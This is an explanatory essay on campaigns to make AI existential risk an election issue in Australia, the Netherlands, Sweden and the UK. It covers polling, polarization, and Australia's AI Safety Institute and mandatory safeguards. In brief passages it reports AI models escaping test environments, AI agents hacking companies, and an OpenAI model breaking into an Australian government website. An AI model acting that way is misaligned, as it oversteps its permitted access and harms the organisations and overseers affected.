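# Should AI existential risk be made an election issue outside the United States?

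## What the proposal is, and the arguments for and against it

AI existential risk is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Since 2024, campaign groups in several countries outside the United States have tried to make it an issue in national elections. They ask parties and candidates what they would do about it, publish the answers before polling day, and hope the winners will feel bound by theirs. Most of these groups campaign on catastrophic AI risk, a broader category that covers any very large harm from AI, including extinction. The broader category suits elections because a candidate can support safety tests for AI that might help someone build a biological weapon without holding any view on extinction.

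The arguments over whether this is wise involve two ideas from the study of elections. The first is salience, the weight an issue has when people decide how to vote. A voter can tell a pollster that AI is frightening and then vote based on rents. Sceptics who stress salience therefore expect election campaigns on AI to achieve nothing. The second is partisan polarization, in which people's views on an issue follow their party, so that one side's support brings the other side's opposition. Sceptics who stress this risk expect the campaigns to do harm.

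Campaigners' demands vary widely. In 2025 Australians for AI Safety, a group that the charity Good Ancestors coordinates, wanted an AI Safety Institute and an Australian AI Act. The institute would be a government body that tests advanced models, studies their risks and advises ministers. The act would put mandatory safeguards on high-risk and general-purpose AI. In Sweden the founders of RegleraAI.nu, a single-issue party for the September 2026 election, wanted their government to press for a worldwide pause on building more capable systems. A party can agree to the Australian measures fairly easily, but agreeing to the Swedish demand means taking a position on where AI as a whole is going.

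### What campaigners do

Campaigns usually begin with an open letter. Australians for AI Safety launched one on 24 March 2025, some weeks before the federal election. The Journal of Cyber Policy published the press release as *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* (2025). Experts signed the letter first, and members of the public could add their names.

The candidate questionnaire comes next. Campaigners send questions to parties or candidates and publish their answers, or report that they did not reply. The answers usually go into a scorecard, a table showing where each party or candidate stands on the group's chosen policies. In the Australian version, voters could open each major party's response and see how experts had rated it, according to another of the group's releases, *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Journal of Cyber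 Policy, 2025).

A scorecard can also grade parties on what they have done. *2025 federal election policy scorecard*, written by John Pane for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, graded Australia's three major parties on how they had voted on six bills. A voting record is harder to fake than a promise, but this method only works on issues that parliaments have voted on, and they have held very few votes on catastrophic AI risk.

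Other tools involve voters directly. The Australian AI campaign's website helped people email local candidates who had not stated a position. Voters can also question candidates at town halls, where candidates have to answer in front of an audience that may notice an evasion. In the same election, the Australian Conservation Foundation, an environmental group, invited its supporters to pledge their votes for climate and nature, and offered to send each pledge to the local candidates. Pledges give a party a rough count of the votes at stake, whereas a questionnaire shows only that a group cares about the subject.

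Many Dutch voters already rely on online voting guides. The best known, the Stemwijzer, reduces the party manifestos to 30 statements that voters agree or disagree with (Dutch News, 2025). A campaign that got one statement on AI risk into such a guide would probably reach many more people than it could with its own scorecard. RegleraAI's founders instead started their own party, because a vote for a single-issue party is almost certainly about that issue.

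### From questionnaire to policy

For a questionnaire to reduce the risk from AI, a series of things has to happen in turn, and each can go wrong.

1. Campaigners ask a party for its position. The party may not reply. Their only sanction is then to publish the blank, which is a weak one if every large party has a blank.
2. The party takes a public position. It may reply without taking one. Australia's Coalition, the main centre-right alliance, used its 2025 answer to attack the Labor government's inaction and gave no clear view on either of the two policies.
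3. The party expects its position to win or lose votes. If hardly anyone votes on AI it will expect neither, and the views of business may then weigh more.
4. The party commits itself to something specific. It may promise only to look into the matter, or promise freely because it will never have to govern.
5. The government acts. Governments drop commitments, including signed ones: Good Ancestors pointed out in its launch post, *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign*, that Australia had undertaken to create a safety institute under the Seoul Declaration of May 2024 and was the only signatory that had not done so. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, did announce one after the election, though an announcement alone does not reveal its cause.
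6. The act affects AI that companies build abroad. American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An Australian law can bind what they sell in Australia and still leave untouched what they train in California.

A plan that depends on this many steps can easily fail. For illustration, if each step had a 70% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole plan would succeed about 12% of the time. Low salience makes success less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a campaign can have some effect without completing every step. Party staff who have to write an answer must first find out what their party thinks, and a minister may act on a briefing that the campaign prompted even if no votes depend on it.

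For a country without large AI developers of its own, the last step depends on other people's decisions. RegleraAI's founders suggest that Sweden could press Washington and Beijing directly, invite other governments to talks, either alone or through the European Union, and set up an institute that helps test new systems.

### How voting systems change the odds

Australia elects its lower house from single-member seats by preferential voting. Voters number every candidate, and if nobody has a majority, officials eliminate the candidate in last place and pass those ballots to the next preference. The Australian Conservation Foundation tells its supporters that this makes it "impossible to waste your vote". Someone who cares most about AI can put a sympathetic minor candidate first and still choose between the big parties by ranking them lower. This gives the big parties a reason to court those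 lower preferences. If neither side wins a majority of seats, the crossbench, the members who belong to neither the government nor the main opposition, can trade its support for policy. Governments need crossbench votes much more often in the Senate, which Australians elect proportionally.

Entry is far easier in the Netherlands. The lower house has 150 seats, and a party needs only 0.67% of the vote, enough for one seat, to get in. In the election before the October 2025 one, 15 parties won seats. As Cursor's *Which party deserves your student vote?* explains, voters in 2025 chose among 27 parties, and parties then had to negotiate to form a coalition. A campaigner can therefore find a sympathetic party fairly easily. The party is most likely to drop its promise during coalition talks, when a small party gives up most of its programme to keep the parts it cares about.

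Sweden also uses proportional representation, with a 4% threshold, but its eight parliamentary parties form two blocs. Ahlander and Ringstrom (2026), in *Swedish PM Kristersson's Moderates party wants to form majority government*, reported five months before the vote that the prime minister already planned a four-party government including the Sweden Democrats, an anti-immigration party. When parties choose their partners that early, a pledge from a party in the losing bloc is unlikely to become policy in the next four years.

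In the United Kingdom the candidate with the most votes in each seat wins, so a party can take a large majority of seats with about a third of the national vote, as Labour did in 2024. Small parties with thinly spread support win almost no seats. The success of an election campaign on AI risk therefore depends almost entirely on the position of whichever large party is about to win, but with a majority, that party would have no coalition partner who might bargain away a manifesto commitment.

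### The case for

Parties have more reason to court voters before an election than after it. Good Ancestors based its appeal on this point, calling the weeks before the vote a "high-leverage opportunity" to secure commitments. It also cited forecasts of about a 40% chance of a hung parliament, in which small parties and independents might hold the balance of power. Labor won an outright majority, so the crossbench did not gain that power in the lower house, but a 40% chance was reason enough to ask crossbenchers for commitments.

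A stronger argument for campaigning now, if its premise is right, is that there may be little time left. Good Ancestors thought transformative AI was possible within a few years. The Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* summarises a white paper in which the group warned, after the election, of a "critical window". An Australian parliament lasts up to three years, a Dutch or Swedish one four, and a British one five. RegleraAI's founders warned that the 2026 election could be Sweden's last. On their view, if a movement waits for public concern to grow, the next election may come after the decisive events. Someone who expects slower progress would lose little by sitting out one election, and much of the disagreement about campaigning stems from different expectations about when transformative AI will arrive.

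Some supporters argue on democratic grounds rather than tactical ones. AISIG's *Why the Struggle for Safe AI Must Be Political* applies the political theorist Robert Dahl's principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a chance to take part in making it. AI affects nearly everybody and a few companies control it, so on this argument the public has a claim to decide what counts as safe. Maja Fjaestad, interviewed about a Swedish report on AI in *Politiken måste intressera sig för AI* (Säfvelin, 2026), complained that AI is a political question that nobody currently treats as one. A more practical argument is that parties feel more urgency to produce concrete policy the more politicized a subject becomes. *AI governance in the spotlight*, a study of Dutch manifestos from 2023, starts from this claim but could not test it with manifestos from a single election.

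### Salience and size

The salience objection is that a party loses nothing by ignoring a subject on which hardly anyone votes. Anish Sinha, in *The election campaign ignored AI. It's a dangerous blind spot*, reports hearing no serious mention of AI from the major parties or in the televised debates during Australia's 2025 campaign. Chris McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, expects AI to go from not being an issue in the 2024 American presidential election to being the top issue in 2028, but this is a forecast, and it is about the United States.

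The other objection is that a middle-sized country cannot matter. Heath (2026), in *Då är loppet redan kört*, recounts a radio debate in which Niels Paarup-Petersen of Sweden's Centre Party argued that the United States and China would carry on whatever Sweden did, and a minister was similarly doubtful of national influence. Heath accepts that they would carry on, but not that Sweden therefore cannot matter, since countries also prepare for pandemics and financial crises they cannot abolish. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* that an AI safety institute would give Australia a part in guiding the technology.

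### The polarization argument

American advocates of AI safety have developed this argument most fully, with Democrats and Republicans in mind. Most voters lack the time or background to form their own view on technical subjects such as AI safety testing, so they take a cue from politicians they already trust. When a party leader adopts the cause, that leader's supporters warm to it, but supporters of the other party take it as a sign that people like them are against it. Politicians on that side then find it politically harder to support the cause, even if they had privately agreed with it, and some discover that attacking it is popular.

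If AI risk becomes a partisan issue, the damage appears when power changes hands. While a subject stays with officials, experts and a few interest groups, policy tends to move in small steps. Once parties compete over it, policy can move a long way in either direction, and a new government has a reason to undo its predecessor's work. This looks especially bad for AI, because safeguards have to stay in place for as long as companies build dangerous systems, and a cause that wins half the time would leave long gaps. People who hold this view therefore look for backers in both parties before they promote a bill, and avoid disputes that already divide left from right. Some would prefer that presidential candidates not mention AI safety in speeches at all, because they would do so to score points against the other side.

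Climate policy is the usual warning about what happens when an issue becomes partisan. American voters of both parties held fairly similar views on climate change in the 1990s, then their leaders moved apart and the voters followed. Australia is a closer parallel because its carbon price came about through the balance-of-power route that AI campaigners hoped for in 2025. The 2010 election produced a hung parliament, Labor governed with the support of the Greens and independents, and together they passed the carbon price in 2011. The Coalition campaigned against it, won the next election and repealed it in 2014, two years after it took effect. Climate policy was less divisive in Britain, where nearly all MPs voted for the Climate Change Act of 2008 and it did not become a partisan issue for well over a decade, until the Conservatives promised in 2025 to repeal it.

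Scorecards are particularly risky here because their ticks and crosses can act as partisan cues. The 2025 Australian graphic had a green tick beside the Greens and question marks beside Labor and the Coalition. A conservative voter glancing at it might well have concluded that AI safety was a Greens cause.

### Replies to it

A cause can become partisan even when its advocates stay out of elections. American advocates worked quietly with the Biden administration, which issued an executive order on AI in 2023; President Trump revoked it on returning to office in 2025. Some advocates say the association with Biden was enough to turn many Republicans against measures they had been fairly neutral about. Others who dealt with Republican staff describe the opposition as shallow, more a rejection of Biden than of AI safety. Quiet work with a sitting government does not always have this effect. In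 Britain, a Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and Labour kept it under a new name after winning the 2024 election.

Other critics deny that partisanship is so bad. They argue that much policy, including on the environment and abortion, came from one side organising and winning, and that an idea that offends nobody is easy to ignore. garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, argues that a politician who adopts a popular position gains from it and the position does not suffer. The examples are American. Trump gave way on tariffs under fierce partisan criticism because the tariffs were unpopular, and many right-wingers agreed with Bernie Sanders's opposition to a brand of surveillance camera while saying how much they disliked him. YouGov polling, in *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, gives the argument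 some support. The gap that has opened in the United States since 2023 comes from rising worry among liberals (42% to 61%), while worry among conservatives barely changed (45% to 44%). Still, conservatives might have grown more worried too if the subject had stayed neutral. garrison also limits the claim to issues that are both popular and salient, a condition AI may not meet where few people vote on it.

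The reply with most bearing outside the United States is that in a multiparty system several parties can share an issue. With two parties, winning one over can mean losing half the country. Dutch parliamentary questions from September 2026 show how differently things can go:

- Stoffer (2026), in *De veiligheidsrisico's van geavanceerde kunstmatige intelligentie*, asked the government on behalf of the SGP, a small orthodox Protestant party, about AI researchers' warnings, among them that AI might wipe out humanity.
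- Nicolaï (2026), a senator for the Party for the Animals, asked whether national-security law covers a danger that comes from an AI system's own behaviour, with no hostile person behind it.
- El Boujdaini of the liberal party D66 and Zwinkels of the Christian Democrats jointly asked about AI models that had broken out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. The state secretary, Aerdts (2026), in *Uitstel beantwoording vragen van de leden El Boujdaini en Zwinkels*, needed more time to answer.

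These parties have little else in common. But asking a parliamentary question doesn't commit a member to anything, and the parties may stop agreeing once someone proposes an expensive policy. Rudy van Belkom, who started a Dutch voting guide on technology, already calls digitization a polarizing subject in IO+'s *Third edition of Technology Voting Guide ready for use* (2025).

Sweden is a harder test because its parties form two blocs, which can make a multiparty system behave much like a two-party one. In the radio debate that Heath describes, the presenter asked for a show of hands on a major tax review, and the parties split exactly by bloc, four against four. When she asked about pausing the most powerful AI systems, only the Green Party's representative raised a hand. The blocs had not divided over AI risk, mainly because almost no party had taken it up. Arpi (2026), in *AI-revolutionen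 kräver mer än politikersvar*, observed that in the Swedish campaign a subject that fits neither left nor right soon became an argument about conditions for business. Campaigners there have tried to keep AI risk from becoming either bloc's issue. Three months after the election, Hådén (2026), in *Bred samlingsregering mot AI-hoten*, called on behalf of Pause AI Sverige for the blocs to work together on it.

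## What surveys show about voters' concern, priorities and party differences

Most Australians tell pollsters that AI worries them. In early 2024, University of Queensland researchers asked a national sample whether preventing human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and about 8 in 10 agreed (Noetel, Saeri and Graham, *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority*, 2024). About 9 in 10 wanted a national AI regulator like the one that approves medicines. When respondents picked three AI priorities for the government, preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes came top, ahead of reducing job losses. A fund from the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI risk, paid for the survey, but the researchers set quotas by age, gender and state and adjusted the results to match the census.

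In October 2025 the polling company Roy Morgan asked Australians whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades". A quarter said yes, up from 20% in 2023, according to its *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025). Before that question, the 65% who said AI creates more problems than it solves had explained why in their own words. Their five most common reasons were lost thinking skills and creativity (20%), inaccuracy (19%), environmental damage (18%), misinformation (17%) and job losses (14%), and did not include extinction. Much of the concern that campaigners can point to is therefore about other things, and a party could respond to it with a policy on deepfakes or data centres.

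Only 30% of Australians thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, the lowest share among the 47 countries in a study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG. Campaigners publicised the results just before Australia's 2025 election. The study mostly covered trust and everyday use, so it provides little evidence about views on catastrophic risk.

The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) is the most useful source on change over time. The institute, a foreign-policy think tank, asks people to choose whether AI's potential benefits to society outweigh its potential risks or the risks outweigh the benefits. The share choosing risks rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in March 2026. But six weeks before the March poll, the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) put the share at 46%. Opinion is unlikely to have moved 18 points in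 six weeks, so the difference probably comes from the questions or the samples. Lowy's question offers only two answers, so people who think the risks and benefits are about even have to choose one.

In November Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026) reported a new Lowy figure of 65%, up one point. Between the two reports, AI agents had hacked real companies and the agents' developers had admitted it, but Xinhua did not say when the interviews took place. The rise is also well within the margin of error, about two points for such a sample. The question measures growing alarm poorly, because someone who went from mildly uneasy to badly frightened would give the same answer both times.

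| Survey | Fieldwork and sample | Question, shortened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noetel and colleagues | January–February 2024; 1,141 adults | Should preventing extinction from AI be a global priority? | About 80% agreed |
| Melbourne and KPMG | November 2024–January 2025; over 48,000 people in 47 countries | Do the benefits of AI outweigh the risks? | 30% of Australians said yes |
| Roy Morgan | 2–4 October 2025; 3,543 adults, by text message | Does AI present a risk of human extinction within two decades? | 25% said yes |
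| Safe AI Campaign | 20–28 January 2026; 2,010 adults | Do the risks outweigh the benefits? | 46% said yes |
| Lowy Institute | 2–15 March 2026; 2,013 adults | Which are greater, the potential risks or the potential benefits? | 64% said the risks |

### Why agreement is not salience

Polls that ask about AI prompt an answer even from people who have not thought about it for a month. Respondents can agree that extinction is worth preventing without accepting higher taxes, giving up a preferred candidate, or saying whether AI matters more than the price of electricity.

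The Queensland researchers partly addressed this problem in 2025 by asking 933 people about trade-offs. As Noetel reported in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026), 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if that cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life. When they had to choose, 74% worried that the government would regulate AI too little and 26% that it would regulate too much. These answers are harder to dismiss as politeness towards the interviewer. But the delay was hypothetical, and the alternative was faster AI, which many people don't particularly want. The survey didn't ask people to choose between AI safety and other priorities, such as a shorter wait for surgery.

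Housing shows how large the gap between concern and salience can be. *The 2025 Australian Federal Election* (Cameron, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the Australian Election Study, which has surveyed voters after every federal election since 1987. Among homeowners, 54% said housing affordability was "extremely important" to their vote, but only 4% named it as their most important issue. These answers can both be sincere, since a voter can care about housing and still care more about something else.

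### What voters said mattered most

Voters in the election study chose which of ten issues had been the most important to them and their families during the campaign. The cost of living came first with 36%, followed by health (13%) and management of the economy (12%). Taxation, housing and immigration each had between 6% and 10%. Climate change had 5%, half its share in 2022, and the environment and national security each had 3%.

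AI was not on the list, and the published shares add up to 100% without an "other" answer, so the study cannot show how many voters would have chosen AI. The researchers had picked issues that were widely debated in the campaign, so the omission suggests that AI was not prominent. AI would probably have received less than the 3% that national security did, but this is a guess, and the wording of the question may have favoured household worries.

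AI can rank high when a survey lists it as an option. In July 2025 the National Security College at the Australian National University asked people about 15 threats, and the use of AI to attack people and businesses came first, at 77%, according to Startup Daily. But the list covered only security threats, not issues like rents or hospitals, and an attack that uses AI is a much more familiar idea than losing control of it.

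In the 2025 Dutch national election study, voters instead scored 13 themes from 0 to 10 by how much priority the next government should give them. Huijsmans, Harteveld and colleagues reported in *Veelstemmig* that housing and health care averaged about 8, while agriculture, climate and diversity scored lowest. AI was not on this list either. Voters could give every theme a high score, so this is a weaker test of salience than asking for a single top issue.

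The Dutch study is still useful for judging campaigns because it recorded scores at the start of the campaign, during it, in its last three days and after the vote. The ranking hardly changed. A small group with a scorecard is unlikely to move a new theme up the list during a campaign if all the parties and broadcasters together could not.

Voters also need to know which party to support on an issue. Huijsmans and colleagues found that people were more likely to vote for a party they associated with a theme, especially if they thought the theme was important. Yet about one in five voters could not say which party came to mind first on housing, the highest-priority theme. A scorecard could help if it reached enough people who already cared about AI.

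### How many votes would matter

A small group of voters can still decide a close seat, but 1% is not always enough. In an invented example, 100,000 people vote and the winner beats the runner-up by 51,500 to 48,500. If an AI campaign had persuaded 1,000 of the winner's voters to switch to the runner-up, the winner would still have won, but the margin would have fallen from 3,000 votes to 1,000, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other.

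The same 1,000 switchers would change the result if the original margin had been below 2,000, and would produce a tie if it had been exactly 2,000. The campaign would need more than 1,500 switchers to overturn the margin of 3,000. In general, the share of voters who switch has to be more than half the margin.

This calculation overstates the campaign's effect because it assumes that everyone switches in the same direction. If 600 people moved towards the runner-up and 400 moved the other way, the margin would shrink by only 400 votes. Under Australian preferential voting, some people who care about AI will put a sympathetic minor candidate first but rank the major parties in the same order as they would have anyway. If that candidate is eliminated, their votes will go to the same major party as they would have without the campaign.

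In the Netherlands, 1% of the national vote wins about one and a half seats wherever those voters live, so a Dutch party has some reason to court a group of that size. An Australian party has to consider how many of them live in marginal seats. None of the polls above measured whether 1% of voters in either country would change their vote over AI.

### Whether concern follows party

According to the polarization argument, voters will divide over AI once their parties do. Little published evidence shows whether voters outside the United States have divided this way. The Lowy Institute found the same trend across age, education and income groups but did not publish results by party. Roy Morgan broke down the answers to its extinction question by sex, age, state and region, but not by party.

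Very large majorities limit how far apart the parties' voters can be. The Coalition won about 32% of first-preference votes in 2025. If the Queensland figure is right, 90% of voters want an AI regulator. Even if the other 10% all voted for the Coalition, about 69% of Coalition voters would still want one. So a Coalition promise to create a regulator would probably not have upset most of its supporters, at least before anyone campaigned against it.

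The same method tells us very little when opinion is more evenly divided. The 26% who feared too much regulation could in principle make up four-fifths of Coalition voters, or they could be spread evenly across the parties. Voters who generally support a regulator might therefore disagree widely about how strict it should be, and the parties would most likely start fighting over that question.

In Roy Morgan's poll, 32% of people aged 25 to 34 saw a risk of extinction within two decades, against 21% of those over 65. Cameron and colleagues found that younger Australians lean towards Labor and the Greens, so the age difference would suggest more concern among those parties' voters. But people in country areas, where the Coalition is usually stronger, were slightly more likely to see the risk than people in cities (28% against 24%), which would suggest the opposite. Neither difference is large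 enough to suggest much of a party gap.

Nuclear power is an example of a partisan technology in Australia. The Coalition went into the 2025 election promising seven nuclear power stations, and Labor attacked the cost. Nuclear power was supported by 62% of Coalition voters, 25% of Labor voters and 14% of Greens voters. A single survey cannot show how much of that gap the parties created and how much already existed. Some voters may be less likely to adopt a party's position, since a quarter of Australians no longer feel close to any party, the highest share the election study has recorded.

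In the United States, YouGov has repeatedly asked about AI ending humanity, and its results show that liberals have become much more worried than conservatives. YouGov's categories are ideological, but they match the two parties fairly closely. Australia has no comparable series that asked the same question before and after the 2025 election and published the answers by party. Such a series could have shown whether a scorecard that favoured the Greens put Coalition voters off the issue. Without it, there is no good evidence on whether polarization has begun among Australian voters.

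### What polls cannot show about a campaign

Australians became more worried about AI between 2024 and 2026, according to the Lowy figures, and a campaign took place in the middle of that period. Over the same two years, AI systems also became far more capable and many more people used them at work, so the rise in worry is almost no evidence of the campaign's effect.

Ordinary polls are also too small to detect an effect that might matter. If a campaign raised the share of people who vote mainly on AI from 1% to 1.5%, the number of such voters in two polls of 2,000 people each would rise from about 20 to about 30, a difference that chance could easily produce. A better test would be to interview many more people before and after the campaign, include AI among the possible answers, and compare places the campaign reached with similar places it did not.

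Even that test would miss any direct influence a questionnaire had on party staff or ministers. Evidence of that influence has to come from what parties wrote and what ministers later did.

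## Australia 2025: the scorecard, the parties' answers and what the government did

Australians for AI Safety began in 2023, when the Labor government asked for public comments on how to regulate AI. Good Ancestors, a charity that proposes policies on long-term problems, helped people respond. The new group sent the industry minister, Ed Husic, a joint letter asking him to recognise catastrophic and existential risks from AI. Greg Sadler, who runs Good Ancestors, also coordinates Australians for AI Safety and speaks for it. By the May 2025 election, Sadler and colleagues had been lobbying the same government for almost two years, so it is hard to separate the effects of the election campaign from those of their other work.

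They were also asking for an AI Safety Institute, which the government had already promised. Husic made the promise at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, but little happened afterwards. When a Senate committee reported on AI that November, the independent senator David Pocock recommended an institute, but neither major party took a position, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy. In January 2025 Good Ancestors asked the Treasury, in its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26*, to spend A$8–50 million a year on one. It argued mainly on economic grounds, saying that an institute would help people trust AI and therefore adopt it sooner.

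### The campaign

In the open letter of 24 March 2025, the group asked for the institute, well funded and independent, and for an AI Act that would set mandatory guardrails and clear legal liability for developers and deployers.

The organisers deliberately limited their requests to measures that an Australian government could realistically adopt. Husic had already consulted on guardrails and published a proposal, so the next government would only have to finish work that was under way. This made it easier for a party to agree, but it also made success harder to interpret, because a campaign for something a government was going to do anyway will look effective even if it made no difference.

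More than 200 people had signed by 7 April, according to Australians for AI Safety's *The $600 Billion Question* (2025). An online town hall followed two days later. The organisers had invited Husic, the Coalition's Sussan Ley and David Shoebridge, who speaks for the Greens on AI, and Shoebridge had accepted. The expert panel included Jisoo Kim, a former digital media adviser to the Coalition prime minister Scott Morrison. The organisers told supporters in the event notice, *Australia's AI Crossroads*, that taking part would show politicians that people cared about transformative AI.

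The scorecard went online with the letter in March, and the group updated it as positions came in. It announced the full results on 30 April, three days before the vote and more than a week after early voting opened. The group's press releases did not name the experts who rated the major parties' responses or give the criteria they used. The group had chosen the policies as well as the questions, so a tick meant that a party agreed with the group, and a party that believed existing regulators could handle AI could not score well.

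### The parties' answers

Four parties fully backed both policies: the Greens, the Animal Justice Party, the Indigenous-Aboriginal Party and Trumpet of Patriots, a right-wing populist party funded by the mining businessman Clive Palmer. Pocock and other independents also endorsed the policies. The Libertarian Party generally opposed them and called them "government schemes", according to the Journal of Cyber Policy.

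Labor gave no clear position, although its minister had promised in Seoul to create an institute. The Coalition replied that Labor had "completely failed to take decisive action or provide clarity and policy direction", but proposed nothing itself. Taylor Hawkins of Foundations for Tomorrow, a group that supported the campaign, called this "policrastination".

The Coalition had taken much the same line before the campaign. In November 2024, Coalition senators McGrath and Reynolds replied to the Senate committee in *Dissenting report*, calling the government's inaction on AI "a disgrace". The committee had recommended a law covering high-risk AI across the whole economy. The senators did not necessarily oppose an AI Act, but wrote that it should be a last resort because it would hurt productivity. The scorecard therefore seems to have led the Coalition to restate its existing position more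 vaguely, rather than adopt a new one.

Support from both the Greens and the right-wing Trumpet of Patriots shows that AI safety had not yet become a left-wing cause among the smaller parties. But Trumpet of Patriots won no seats, and a party with no prospect of governing can endorse a policy without having to fund it or defend it to business groups. Polarization would matter most between Labor and the Coalition, and neither had said enough to show whether they disagreed. The campaign's graphic also named the Greens but grouped smaller parties as "Others", so anyone who saw only the graphic would not have learned that a right-wing party agreed with the Greens.

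### After the vote

Labor won 94 of the 150 seats in the lower house on 3 May, so it did not need the crossbenchers whose commitments the campaign had collected. It lacked a majority in the Senate, but could pass a bill there with the votes of either the Greens or the Coalition. The Greens had endorsed an AI Act, so Labor could very likely have passed one if it had wanted to.

Husic lost his post after the election. His successor, Tim Ayres, received the open letter on his first day, 14 May. The group also sent it to Andrew Charlton, the new assistant minister for technology. By August Labor was split. Ayres preferred lighter regulation, while Husic, now on the backbench, wanted a comprehensive framework. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic reform, had recommended pausing work on mandatory guardrails.

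Good Ancestors responded with a survey of 64 experts in AI and public policy, and publicised it in Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025). 86% of the experts judged existing measures inadequate against the misuse of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and 80% judged them inadequate against AI agents acting without authorisation. The experts may not be typical, because an advocacy group chose them, but the survey went beyond the open letter by identifying particular threats that no existing regulator covered.

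Ayres and Charlton announced the AI Safety Institute on 25 November. Startup Daily's *The Australian government is launching an AI safety institute* (2025) described it as a promise Labor had made before the election. This was probably the Seoul promise, since the scorecard had found no clear position from Labor three days before the vote. Ayres did not say how much the government would spend.

A week later the government released its National AI Plan, which included the institute but relied on existing laws and voluntary standards instead of an AI Act. Cyber Daily's *Reactions to Labor's National AI Plan mixed* reported that Shoebridge called the institute a "toothless tiger" and accused Labor of "abandoning AI guardrails under the guise of a delay". The head of an Australian AI company was glad that the government had avoided sweeping regulation, but he also used the phrase "toothless tiger",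 because he thought the institute might have little power if Australians bought all their AI from abroad.

The Coalition criticised the plan for its energy policy and for giving unions a voice in how workplaces use AI, but it agreed with the government's rejection of an AI act. O'Brien, Hawke and Kennedy (2025) wrote in *Tim Ayres' Early Christmas Present for the Unions* that they were "pleased to see the Government reject an AI Act" and that the Coalition had been warning against one for months. That is a harder position than the senators had taken a year earlier. The scorecard probably did not cause the change, because the Coalition's stated objection was about productivity and Labor had moved the same way. Labor and the Coalition were now on one side of the question and the Greens on the other, which isn't the split that people who worry about polarization usually have in mind.

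### What the institute does

The institute was running by mid-2026, headed by Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist. In May, Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes to share testing methods and expertise. In a July speech, *AI Safety Forum*, Charlton said the institute had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month. The institute also advises regulators but is not a regulator itself.

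Charlton described two research projects. One, with the Gradient Institute, looks at what can go wrong when many AI agents interact, including failures in which no single organisation has made a mistake. The other, which Australia's national science agency leads, studies how to check that very capable systems do what their designers intended. Both bear directly on loss of control, which a government institute could easily have neglected in favour of scams and deepfakes. Charlton opened the speech by asking whether humans remain in control of what AI does.

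At least one of the campaign's supporters now works there. Paul Salmon, a professor who had signed the open letter, joined as head of safety science research in July 2026.

The budget is small. *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) puts it at A$29.4 million over four years, or about A$7.4 million a year. This is slightly below the range Good Ancestors had proposed. Singapore spends about A$11 million a year, and Britain allocated its institute about A$460 million in its 2025 spending review. Weatherall, a law professor who had sat on the town hall panel, doubted the Australian budget was enough.

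### The return of mandatory rules

The decision against new legislation lasted less than eight months. In his speech *AI in Australia's interests* on 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Albanese (2026) announced mandatory standards for AI, with a bill to follow in early 2027. He talked mostly about data centres, copyright, jobs and national sovereignty, and said that the government did not want to legislate for "every possible eventuality or risk". The speech barely addressed the open letter's requests.

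Other pressures explain the timing fairly well. Middleton (2026) reported in *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time* that state governments were competing for investment and technology companies were complaining that policy was incoherent. Some in the Labor Party wanted to offer AI companies legal exemptions, while others wanted to keep the technology tightly contained. Albanese stepped in shortly before the party's national conference.

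The speech also announced a coordinating Office of AI in the prime minister's department. *Australia is changing course on AI* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Shoebridge complained that the office would have no statutory powers, while the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, complained that it would mean "more bureaucracy". This was a more familiar left–right argument about how much to regulate business, and it did not involve extinction.

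In June 2026 an OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website that held health statistics. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general inbox that staff checked once a day. The government ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations.

On 10 November Albanese announced that the standards would include safety and security rules for frontier AI companies operating in Australia, with a new regulator to enforce them. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and report incidents quickly, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). They might also face criminal charges for failing to prevent harmful conduct.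 But the government had not decided on the penalties, and The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) noted that much would depend on which companies counted as "frontier".

| What the campaign asked for in 2025 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An institute that tests frontier models, studies risks and advises government | Operating |
| Good funding for the institute | A$29.4 million over four years |
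| Independence from government | The institute is part of the industry department |
| Mandatory guardrails for general-purpose AI | Promised for frontier companies; bill due in early 2027 |
| Mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI | Mostly left to existing laws and regulators |
| Clear liability for developers and deployers | Penalties promised for breaking the rules; no announced rule on who is liable for harm |

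In some ways the plan addresses the campaigners' main worry more directly than a general AI Act would have, because it targets the companies that build the most capable models. It still has gaps. In The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026), the software engineer Chetan Arora pointed out that reporting a breach does not prevent it, and wanted companies to set written limits on what each agent may do without a person's approval. Geoff Webb, an AI researcher, wanted the law to make developers and deployers responsible for what their systems do.

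### Did the campaign make a difference?

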